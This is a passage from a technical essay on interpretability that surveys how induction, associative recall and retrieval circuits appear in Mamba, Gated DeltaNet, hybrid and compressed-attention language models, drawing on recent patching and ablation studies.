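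$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t W_B \hat x_t, \qquad C_t = W_C \hat x_t$$

Here $A$ is a set of learned negative numbers, one for each number in the state, and $\Delta_t$ is a positive step size that also depends on the input. With $A=-1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the state's old contents and adds almost nothing new, while a step size of 3 keeps only 5%. The model can therefore skip some tokens and overwrite its state at others.

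A Mamba layer also has a short convolution, which mixes each channel's value at the current position with its values at the previous three positions. The layer then applies a nonlinear function, runs the recurrence, multiplies the result by a gate computed from the current token, and adds the output to the residual stream.

Substituting the recurrence into itself gives

$$h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

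and in general

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = C_t\,(A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$$

The output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, as in attention. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) calls the table of weights $\alpha_{tj}$ a hidden attention matrix. $C_t$ resembles a query, $B_j$ a key and $x_j$ a value. The product that sits between $C_t$ and $B_j$ in each weight has no counterpart in ordinary attention. It shrinks the contribution of position $j$ by an amount that depends on the tokens after $j$.

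There is no softmax, so the weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. When the model computes this sum, it has access only to the state, in which the contributions of the earlier tokens are already mixed together.

Mamba-2, a 2024 successor, makes the effect of this mixing easy to see. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) writes its state as a matrix:

$$S_t = A_tS_{t-1} + x_t(\Delta_t b_t)^T, \qquad y_t = S_t c_t$$

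Suppose there is no decay, every step size is 1, and the model stores three values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ under the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The query $(1,0)$ should retrieve $v_1$, but it returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_3$. Making the query ten times as large multiplies both terms by ten, so the proportion of $v_3$ stays the same. In ordinary attention, scores of 10, 0 and 6 would give the first value 98% of the weight. A state with two-dimensional keys can keep only two values fully separate, however many tokens the text contains.

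### What survives of the 2021 algebra

Mamba has a residual stream, as transformers do, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Researchers can therefore still split a later layer's input into contributions from earlier layers.

The method of freezing attention patterns has a close equivalent. If the step sizes, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are fixed at the values from one run, the recurrence is a linear function of its inputs. Leaving aside the convolution, the nonlinear function and the gate, a layer then becomes

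$$\sum_e \alpha^e \otimes w_{\text{out}}^e\,(w_{\text{in}}^e)^T$$

where $w_{\text{in}}^e$ is the direction that channel $e$ reads from the residual stream and $w_{\text{out}}^e$ is the direction it writes to. An attention head in the 2021 models applied one pattern to 64 dimensions, while each Mamba channel has its own pattern and moves just one. The omitted parts can be frozen too. The gate then rescales the rows of $\alpha^e$, and the convolution blends neighbouring columns.

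The QK circuit survives less well. The match between positions $t$ and $j$ is

$$\hat x_t^T\,\big(W_C^T D_{tj} W_B\big)\,\hat x_j\,\Delta_j$$

where $D_{tj}$ is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. The matrix in brackets has the same role as $W_{QK}$. With rotary position encoding, a Transformer needs a separate QK table for each distance between two tokens. In Mamba, $D_{tj}$ depends on the actual tokens in between, so even a table for each distance would not be enough. The vectors $\hat x$ have also passed through the convolution and a nonlinear function, so one can't extend the matrix to the vocabulary and read off pairs of tokens as in a one-layer attention model.

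Mamba also has far more patterns to examine than a Transformer. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba-based image model, which has 384 channels per layer, with a similar Transformer, which has three heads per layer. Each channel's matrix is a sum of $N$ matrices, one for each number in the state. The channels share $B_t$ and $C_t$ and differ only in their step sizes and decay, so their patterns have much in common. Ali and colleagues averaged over channels to map which image regions mattered. This is reasonable for a heat map, but it could hide a few channels that perform induction.

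### Recalling one value out of 32

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven architectures on associative recall, in which a model sees key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must give that key's value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and the query "C", the answer is 3. Each text had 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, with separate tokens for keys and values. The researchers trained two-layer models of five widths on about 100,000 texts, tuned the learning rate for each, and computed the loss only on the answer.

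To find out how the models did it, they used activation patching. They replaced the relevant key in the text with another token, so that the model could no longer answer, and then restored the original activation at one position in the input to the second layer. There are three informative positions:

- **The value.** If restoring this activation brings back the answer, the first layer has already recorded the key next to its value. This is what a previous-token head does in an induction circuit.
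- **The query.** If this position works, the first layer has already delivered the answer to the end of the text. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.
- **The key.** If this position works, the second layer does the whole job.

At a width of 256, the average probability of the correct answer was as follows:

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
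|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention without softmax that can run with a fixed-size state. Its best accuracy was 98.9%, at a width of 128. Guessing among the 32 values in the text would give about 3%.

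Attention and Based models clearly store the key at the value's position. Mamba and DeltaNet do almost as well on the task, but restoring the activation at that position has no effect on either. Mamba seems to retrieve the answer in its first layer without any intermediate record. The only exception among the tuned Mamba models had a width of 32 and retrieved the answer in its second layer.

A lack of storage space is unlikely to explain why Mamba falls short of attention here. Each token needs at most 13 bits, so 32 pairs of tokens need at most 832 bits, which would fit in 26 numbers of 32 bits each. The state of a Mamba layer of width 256 contains many more numbers than that.

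### Induction inside a single layer

A Mamba layer moves information between positions twice, first in the convolution and then in the recurrence. Patching the input to the next layer shows only the combined result. In Based, these two steps are in separate layers, so the same patch falls between them. The apparent difference between the architectures could therefore come from where the researchers patched.

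Arora and colleagues tested whether Mamba needs its short convolution for associative recall by shortening it. Mamba failed at the task when the filter covered only the current token or was removed, but learned it with a filter of two tokens. Based also failed when the researchers replaced its short convolution with a long one. Hyena has a short convolution and still does badly, so a short convolution isn't sufficient for associative recall.

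They then patched the convolution's output. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a useful degree, the first layer's convolution carried each key to the position of the next key, just after the value. In "A 2 C 3", the filter at "C" covers "A", "2" and "C", so the layer can write "2" into its state with "A" as the key. Only one model carried the key to the value's position, as an attention model does, and it did so in the second layer. A two-token filter can't reach from the next key back to the previous one, so models with that filter presumably join the pair at the value instead.

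According to Arora and colleagues, Mamba performs induction because it first associates the key with its value and then retrieves the value. This is a fair use of the term if "induction" refers to the algorithm. The convolution serves the same function as a previous-token head, or as the smeared keys that allowed one-layer Transformers to perform induction, and the recurrence serves the same function as the induction head.

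One Mamba layer is enough for the induction task because it has two steps that mix positions. The theorem that one-layer Transformers can't solve the task at small sizes therefore doesn't apply to Mamba. A one-layer Mamba of width 256 gave the right answer 96.25% of the time, compared with 91.25% for two layers, whereas one-layer attention failed.

A convolution also has the advantage that token order is built into it. Removing the position embeddings from the attention model reduced its accuracy from 100% to 5.62%, presumably because it could no longer identify the preceding token. Most of the state space models did better without position embeddings.

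### When the key is not next to the value

In ordinary language, the two items to associate are often several words apart. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a model may have to say who ate the chicken. Arora and colleagues created a task called associative treecall to test this kind of association. A random grammar generates a string of symbols with a hidden tree structure, and the model must name the parent of a given symbol. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so a filter that always looks one or two tokens back can't solve the task in general.

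Mamba equalled or beat the other architectures at every width. Most of the mechanisms were the same as before, with attention and Based storing the association at the value and Mamba retrieving in a single layer. But Mamba now learned the task even without its convolution, reaching 93.4% at a width of 256, compared with 92.2% for Based. Patching showed that this version used two layers and stored the association at the value after the first. The recurrence in the first layer now served the function of the previous-token head.

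It isn't clear why Mamba can do this here but not in associative recall. The new task has variable distances, but it also has a vocabulary of 20 symbols instead of 8,192, which should make associations much easier to learn. Varying the vocabulary and the distance separately would show which matters.

Some of the accuracy also reflects memorisation, since the grammar makes some parents more likely than others. When the researchers kept 20% of the possible question-and-answer combinations out of training, the attention model scored 95.62% on familiar combinations and 68.12% on new ones. H3, which had failed at associative recall, did better on new combinations than Mamba at three of the five widths. The patching results were largely the same for familiar and new combinations, so the mechanisms don't come only from memorisation.

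### How much a fixed-size state can copy

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on copying for any model with a fixed-size state. The model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of size $D$, followed by a marker, and must then repeat the string.

Once it has read the marker, everything it writes depends only on its state. If there are $|\mathcal S|$ possible states, it can produce at most $|\mathcal S|$ different outputs, so it can correctly copy at most $|\mathcal S|$ of the $D^L$ possible strings:

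$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|\mathcal S|}{D^L}$$

A model whose state has fewer than $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits therefore fails on more than half of all strings. For 300 random letters, the threshold is about 1,410 bits. More computation doesn't lower this threshold, because the proof allows any rule for updating the state and any number of parameters.

A two-layer Transformer can copy much longer strings with few parameters. In the construction by Jelassi and colleagues, the first layer gives each position a code for the last $n$ tokens, and the second finds the earlier place with the same code and copies the token that followed. This is induction with a longer match. It can fail only if some sequence of $n$ tokens appears twice in the string. For a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of size $D$, the probability of such a repeat is less than $L^2D^{-n}$. For 300 random letters from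 a 26-letter alphabet, this bound is 20% for $n=4$ and 0.8% for $n=5$. The Transformer still needs memory that grows with the text, since it keeps a key and a value for each token, but it has the advantage that this memory grows automatically.

Trained Transformers seem to use a similar method. The researchers took one that had learned to copy and gave it strings in which a sequence of tokens appeared twice. Repeats of up to four tokens had little effect on accuracy, but longer ones reduced it, as they would if the model were matching about five tokens.

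The limit on memory explains little of the gap between Mamba and Transformers in practice, because a model with enough memory to store a text may not learn to do so. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, far more than most of the tests required. Yet Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as a Transformer to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When it was trained on strings of up to 50 letters, its accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer.

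In another of their tests, each model had to find a short sequence in a longer string and give the tokens that came after it. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the sequence to find was given at the end. It did perfectly at every length tested when the sequence was given at the beginning, because it could check for that sequence and ignore everything else. Induction is the harder case, since a model has to store associations before the input shows which one it will need.

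The gap also appears in pretrained models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia Transformers of similar size, trained on the same data. Mamba was slightly better at predicting that data. But a Pythia model with 410 million parameters copied passages of ordinary text far better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, and was better at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. When the researchers shuffled the words in 300-token passages, making them harder to compress, the largest Mamba model never copied one correctly.

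These results don't count against Mamba running the induction algorithm. It may run the algorithm on the information kept in its state, but fail when the association it needs is missing or too mixed up with others.

### The induction circuit in a pretrained Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for this algorithm in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers, trained on ordinary text. They used path patching on sequences of the form A B ... A, and worked backwards from the prediction of B:

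1. They patched each layer's state just before the second A, using a sequence with a different token in place of B. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect on B's logit, followed by layer 20.
2. They patched the inputs to layer 17's state one position at a time. Only the position after B mattered much.
3. They patched the inputs to the convolution at that position. Those from A and from B both mattered.

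The convolution combines A and B one position late, and the recurrence carries the pair forward until A appears again. The researchers call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it occurs. Arora and colleagues later found the same arrangement in models trained only on associative recall. The evidence that the circuit is real is much more convincing because two groups found the same unexpected detail using different models and tasks.

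Wang, Ge and colleagues describe their comparison with Transformers as qualitative. They traced one circuit in one small model and didn't measure how much of the model's in-context learning depends on it. They also compared features of the Mamba model with those of a similar-sized Pythia model. The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in Mamba was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different random seeds. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether more complex circuits are similar.

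### Indirect objects without name-mover heads

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, applied similar methods to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They studied indirect object identification, the task for which researchers had found a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt had three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model has to name the recipient, "Lucas". The model was right about 96% of the time.

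Layer 39 passes much of the task-relevant information between positions. The researchers blocked every layer from passing this information, then unblocked layers one at a time until the model could do the task again. Layer 39 was always the first layer they needed to unblock, and every final set also included layer 15. Patching individual parts of layer 39's convolution showed that it shifts each name one position forward, so the off-by-one motif isn't limited to induction.

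They could also change the answer by editing what entered layer 39's recurrence. For each name, they calculated the average input at the position after it. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's preferred answer more than 95% of the time. Averages taken at any one of the first three name positions also worked at the other two, but they worked much less well in the second sentence, where the names are repeats.

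The layer must therefore receive some information about repetition. Its own convolution reaches only two tokens back in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code, so it can't detect that a name appeared in the previous sentence. An earlier layer must supply that information, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out how. They also did not determine how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. An automatic search produced a circuit with 88% accuracy on new examples, but the circuit identifies only which connections are important, not what each one does. Their results don't show whether Mamba solves the task in the same way as GPT-2.

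### When the units are not heads

Patching and ablation work on any network, so they transfer to Mamba fairly easily, but choosing what to patch is harder than in a transformer. An attention head is a natural unit because it has one attention pattern and its own output matrix, whereas a Mamba layer has hundreds or thousands of channels that share their queries and keys.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use activation subspaces instead of heads. They derive these subspaces from the hidden attention matrices. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, they identify layer 20 as a bottleneck, select the subspaces in it that vary most with the input, and amplify those that matter most for predicting the next token. Similar changes to seven state space models improved scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%.

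This is a useful way to improve a model, but it doesn't locate a circuit. The selection kept 668 of the layer's 768 subspaces, or 87%. Amplifying layer 20 left accuracy on an instruction-following test unchanged at 72.5%, while amplifying the neighbouring layers reduced it. The evidence about induction is weaker. The researchers found that Mamba's states are similar at matching positions in repeated sequences, and that repetition has a stronger effect as the context gets longer. But the states could be similar just because the recent tokens are the same, and the researchers didn't test whether removing any component impaired copying.

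Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one step size, which makes it look more suitable for the usual methods. Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether it is in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* by studying the "state sink", the tendency of Mamba models to use large step sizes at boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line. In a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, they selected the roughly 5% of heads whose step sizes responded specifically to the start of the text. Silencing these heads raised the loss on the next eight tokens by about 2 nats more than silencing random heads did.

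By the usual standard, that would be the circuit. But a second set of 254 heads, chosen for high overall activation, had at least as large an effect and shared only 13 heads with the first. The researchers then removed the heads that were in one set but not the other. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, compared with removing the same number of random heads:

| Model and predicted tokens | All specialists | All high-activation heads | Specialists only | High-activation only |
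|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that no single set of heads is *the* circuit, because in every row of the table at least one set still matters without the shared heads. But the table supports a slightly weaker claim than that there are two independent circuits. Both sets still matter without the shared heads only in the last row. In the other three rows, one set's effect seems to depend on the 11 or 13 heads it shares with the other.

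The step-size signal that identified the specialist heads accounted for little of their effect on the loss. Changing the input that controls these heads' step sizes raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The first intervention was fairly mild, however, because it left a learned default step size in place. The heads do matter for using context. The 2.7-billion-parameter model found a planted fact in a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials, but in none when the specialists were silenced. Silencing the same number of other heads with large step-size signals did not impair this retrieval.

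The same kind of selection worked better for single channels in the original Mamba and for attention heads in Pythia. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing one step size across many channels spreads each function over overlapping groups of heads. Grouping the original Mamba's channels at random didn't reproduce the pattern, so the larger unit size alone isn't the cause. They recommend selecting heads by a second method and then ablating the heads that only one method found, which takes only two extra runs.

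## Models that mix attention with recurrent layers or compress it

Almost all the evidence on induction heads comes from models with attention in every layer. Several recent open-weight models are hybrids, which place a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) names Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H as examples. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 use attention in every layer but compress the keys and values, which changes the QK and OV circuits.

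### The layout of Qwen3-Next

Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3-Next as having 48 layers in 12 groups of four. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, followed by one gated attention layer. Gated attention is ordinary attention, except that the layer multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token.

The main benefit is lower memory use on long texts. Each attention layer stores 1,024 numbers per token (keys and values for two heads of 256 dimensions), so the 12 attention layers together store about 12,300 per token. At the full context of 262,144 tokens, they store 3.2 billion numbers. Using attention in all 48 layers would require four times as many. The 36 Gated DeltaNet layers together store about 19 million numbers, regardless of the text's length.

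Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the recurrent layer. Each of its heads keeps a matrix $S$ and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $k_t$ has length 1, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The layer looks up what it has stored under the new key, erases a share $\beta_t$ of it, and writes the same share of the new value in its place. The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything in the state, so the layer can also clear the state quickly, for example when the topic changes. As in Mamba, a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the update.

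Suppose a text gives the value of "mango" as "wood" and later as "steel". A state that only adds new entries would return a mixture of the two, while a Gated DeltaNet layer with $\beta_t = 1$ returns only "steel".

Mamba-2 has the decay but not the targeted replacement, and the older DeltaNet has the replacement but not the decay. Yang and colleagues compared all three by hiding one fact in a long text and asking for it. The models had 1.3 billion parameters:

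| Layer type | Repetitive filler, 8K tokens | Real essays, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 98.8% | 18.6% |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4% | 56.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8% | 92.2% |

Mamba-2 loses information too quickly in the first test, and DeltaNet's memory fills up with irrelevant material in the second. Gated DeltaNet handles both tests, but its accuracy on the essays falls to 29.6% at 8K tokens.

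Adding attention to a recurrent model helps retrieval more than improving its update rule. On six retrieval tasks with real data, Yang and colleagues report average scores of 29.8% for Mamba-2, 30.6% for Gated DeltaNet, 37.0% for a Transformer and 39.0% for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention. About three quarters of the gap between Gated DeltaNet and the Transformer comes from one of the six tasks. The hybrid's attention covered only the most recent 2K tokens, but it could reach the whole input because the researchers had cut inputs to that length.

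### Heads that gather and heads that aggregate

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the components that do this retrieval. They mostly used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The model answers with a letter, so it has to know the answer and also find the letter that goes with it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, two heads carry out much of this process. At the line break after each answer option, a gather head in layer 16 attends to that option's tokens and collects their content. An aggregate head in layer 17 then attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks, mostly to the one after the correct option. This resembles an induction circuit, except that the first head summarises a whole segment instead of recording one previous token. The line break token doesn't contain the option's letter, so the aggregate head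 presumably uses the gather head's output in its values as well as its keys.

Bick and colleagues removed every layer after layer 17, and all but one head in each of layers 16 and 17. The remaining model scored 66.3% on MMLU, but its average on tests that depend more on knowledge was 39.1%, compared with 68.5% for the full model. Disabling either of the two heads then reduced the MMLU score to about 25%, which is chance level.

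The full model depends on these heads much less. When it had to look up a value in a list of 20 pairs, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. Disabling the 20 heads that mattered most for such lookups lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, while its average on knowledge tasks fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

The researchers found the same two roles, gathering and aggregating, in state space models, but spread over more components. In a pruned Falcon-Mamba-7B, four gathering channels and four aggregating channels were enough to score 52.3% on MMLU. The channels' hidden attention was more diffuse and often extended from one answer option into the next.

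Arora and colleagues found that small Mamba models perform associative recall within a single layer. Bick and colleagues attribute their different result to using large pretrained models and natural benchmarks. The length of the answers may also matter. Mamba's short convolution can join a key to a value one or two tokens away, but it can't summarise a long answer option, so summarising needs a separate recurrence.

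In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, the attention layers do the aggregation. The researchers chose nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and blocked their attention from the final position, leaving the Mamba-2 layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge average stayed at about 70%. Some drop was inevitable given how they chose the heads, but the result also shows that the Mamba-2 layers could not do the aggregation instead.

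To test whether a recurrent layer can learn the aggregate head's function, Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers separately to imitate each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then combined them into one model. This model scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for the original. Restoring the original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring only that layer's main aggregate head raised it to 44%. Most other single-layer swaps had little effect or lowered the score.

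This locates that model's weakness well, but it makes Mamba-2 look worse at aggregating than it is, because the layers had never trained together. Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from the same Transformer without that restriction, scores 60.7% with no attention.

### Function vectors in Hymba and Zamba2

With few-shot prompts, a model must also work out what the task is. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked in two small hybrid models for function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. Zamba2-1.2B has 37 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Hymba-1.5B runs 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in parallel in each of its 32 layers, then averages the attention and Mamba outputs.

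They scored every head with the patching method that Todd and colleagues used in Transformers. They then steered the models by adding the average outputs of the top 2 to 20% of heads to prompts with no examples. They tested 17 tasks that rely on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, and 16 that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech.

Steering the attention heads improved both hybrids substantially on the knowledge tasks, while steering the Mamba heads helped only marginally. On the passage tasks, steering the Mamba heads consistently made both models worse. In Zamba2, steering the attention heads alone still helped on these tasks, but steering the Mamba heads did enough harm that steering both kinds together gave worse results than steering low-scoring heads. The paper plots these effects without giving exact values.

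The passage tasks are a weak test of function vectors in Zamba2, because the examples barely helped the model and so left little for a function vector to carry. With 16 correct examples, its score (macro-F1, an average over classes) rose from 34.5 to 35.0 on these tasks, compared with a rise from 25.0 to 62.6 on the knowledge tasks.

Hymba's Mamba stream is also more important than the steering results suggest. On the knowledge tasks, steering attention alone worked less well than steering both streams. When Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, the largest drop in performance on these tasks always came from the Mamba head in the first layer. A component can therefore be essential for in-context learning without carrying a summary of the task.

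### Recurrent layers that build the query

Zeng and colleagues tested what the recurrent layers contribute when attention performs the lookup. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about the value of one key and the start of an answer, so the model only had to supply the value. The last token was a formatting mark rather than the key, so an attention head at that position could find the right pair only if the information that the question was about "mango" had already reached it.

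Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers, with an attention layer after each block. When the researchers cut the model off at different depths, retrieval was no better than guessing until they included layer 19, an attention layer they call the reader.

Setting the first block's recurrent output to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%. Doing the same to the block just before the reader cut the reader's attention to the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer.

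Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same pairs but different questions, and copied a block's output at the last token from the first prompt to the second. They call the block before the reader the Address block. Copying its output made the model answer the first prompt's question in 99 of 100 cases. Copying any other block's output had no effect.

The Address block mainly affects the reader's queries. Computing them without the block made the reader much less selective, whereas computing the reader's keys without it made little difference. Copying only the block's recurrent state, just before the last token, redirected 99% of answers, while copying its input at the last token redirected none. The state therefore already holds the key that the question asks about, and the block uses it to build the output that the reader turns into a query.

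The first block has a much simpler role in this task. Retrieval stayed at 100% when the block was replaced with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, although perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. Such a map can't move information between tokens, so other layers must be able to link "mango" to "wood". The study doesn't trace how they make this link, which a previous-token head makes in an induction circuit.

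The same approach worked on six Qwen3.5 models. The percentages are averages over three prompt formats:

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy with them removed | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B, 3B active | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the 27-billion-parameter model, transplanting shows that these blocks together nearly always determine the answer, although removal alone would suggest that they are irrelevant. In the two largest models, no single block could redirect the answer.

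Address blocks can work across model families. Granite-4.0-H was trained independently of Qwen and uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address block in its 1-billion-parameter version with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% with no block and 24% with a linear map alone. Granite blocks worked much less well in Qwen3.5-9B, where accuracy measured at the reader was 46%, compared with 35% with the block removed and 75% with the original.

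These results are compatible with the small steering effects in Hymba and Zamba2. A function vector is an average over many prompts, and averaging removes whatever is specific to one prompt, including the key to look up, so the method could not have detected an Address block. The Address result comes from a single artificial task with short prompts. In the standard induction test, the current token is the thing to look up, so the model might not need a separate block to supply it.

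### What happens to the framework

In a hybrid model, recurrent and attention layers share one residual stream, so composition still applies. When the reader computes its query from the Address block's output, the two are linked by Q-composition, with a recurrent layer in place of the earlier attention head.

The recurrent layer has no softmax attention pattern to inspect, however. As with Mamba, one can unroll its update to find how much the output at position $t$ draws from the value at position $j$:

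$$a_{tj} = \beta_j\,k_j^T M_{j+1}M_{j+2}\cdots M_t\,q_t, \qquad M_i = \alpha_i\big(I-\beta_i k_i k_i^T\big)$$

Here too, each weight depends on the tokens in between, and the erasing step makes the weights even harder to read. Suppose a layer stores $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ under the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal to 1. The query $(1,0)$ returns

$$0.64\,v_1 - 0.48\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_3$$

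The second key is orthogonal to the query, but its value still gets a weight of −0.48. This is a side effect of erasing old content before writing $v_3$.

Some standard methods would miss the recurrent part of the circuit. A search for heads with high prefix-matching scores covers only the attention layers. The 2022 ablations held attention patterns fixed, so removing the Address block under that method would not change where the reader attends. Transplanting worked here because activation patching doesn't need an attention pattern.

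### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Hybrids save memory, but a mixture of layers can also do things that neither kind can do efficiently alone. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves this for a task called parity-conditioned retrieval. The model reads $n$ bits and then a position $j$, and must output

$$Y_j \oplus (Y_1 \oplus Y_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus Y_n)$$

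where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and position 2, the total is odd, which gives 1, and the second bit is 0, so the answer is 1. The model has to keep track of a property of the whole text and also retrieve one item, without knowing in advance which item it will need.

The theorem assumes constant precision, meaning that every number the model stores comes from the same finite set however long the text is. (Some sums may use more digits temporarily.) For a prompt of length $N$, it has three parts:

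- A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two gated attention layers solves the task immediately, with a width that grows only as $\log N$.
- An attention-only model with fixed depth and the same growth in width must first write out intermediate steps, and their number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of $N$.
- A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs at least $n-1$ bits of state, even if it may write as many intermediate steps as it likes.

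In the hybrid, the recurrent layer tracks the parity by flipping between two states whenever it reads a 1. The first attention layer finds the position $j$, the second uses that position as a query to retrieve $Y_j$, and an MLP combines the two bits. Each bit appears twice in the prompt because the proof uses a restricted kind of Gated DeltaNet layer that needs two updates to flip its state.

The limit on attention comes from rounding. If a head spreads its attention over too many positions, every weight rounds to zero, so it can use only a fixed number of positions. The model is then equivalent to a logic circuit of fixed depth and moderate size, which can't compute parity for long inputs. A model can overcome this limit by writing out enough intermediate steps.

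The limit on Gated DeltaNet follows from a counting argument, like the one for copying with a fixed-size state. Two bit strings give the same answers for every $j$ only if they are identical or, when $n$ is odd, opposite in every bit, so there are at least $2^{n-1}$ different sets of answers. The state must be different for each set before the model receives $j$, because writing more steps afterwards can't recover bits that the state has lost.

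The theorem is about growth with length and doesn't explain the performance of current hybrids. Qwen3-Next's recurrent layers hold about 19 million numbers, far more than this task would need at the model's normal context length. The result also depends on the precision assumption, since Steifer notes that attention-only models can compute parity if the numbers that encode position may grow with the text. The theorem doesn't show that training would find the hybrid solution. In that solution, attention builds the query and the recurrent layer supplies an unrelated fact, which differs from the division of labour in Qwen3.5.

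### Attention with compressed keys and values

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeek-V2, saves memory without recurrent layers. Each layer compresses the residual vector at position $j$ into a short vector $c_j$, and all the layer's heads compute their keys and values from it:

$$c_j = W_D x_j, \qquad k_j^h = W_{UK}^h c_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h c_j$$

(The layer also normalises $c_j$, which is left out here.) The model stores $c_j$ instead of separate keys and values for every head. Substituting these into the attention equations gives

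$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T\,W_{UK}^h\,W_D, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\,W_{UV}^h\,W_D$$

Both products now end in $W_D$, which is the same for every head in the layer. If $W_D$ discards a direction in the residual stream, no head in the layer can use these products to match on that direction or copy it.

In the sequence A B ... A, an induction head has to match on the record that A came before B and also copy B. Both the record and B's identity must pass through $W_D$ at B's position, whereas in ordinary attention a head's keys and values can read from entirely different directions.

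Position takes a separate route. Each key has a second part that comes directly from $x_j$ and uses rotary encoding, which adds another term to the attention score:

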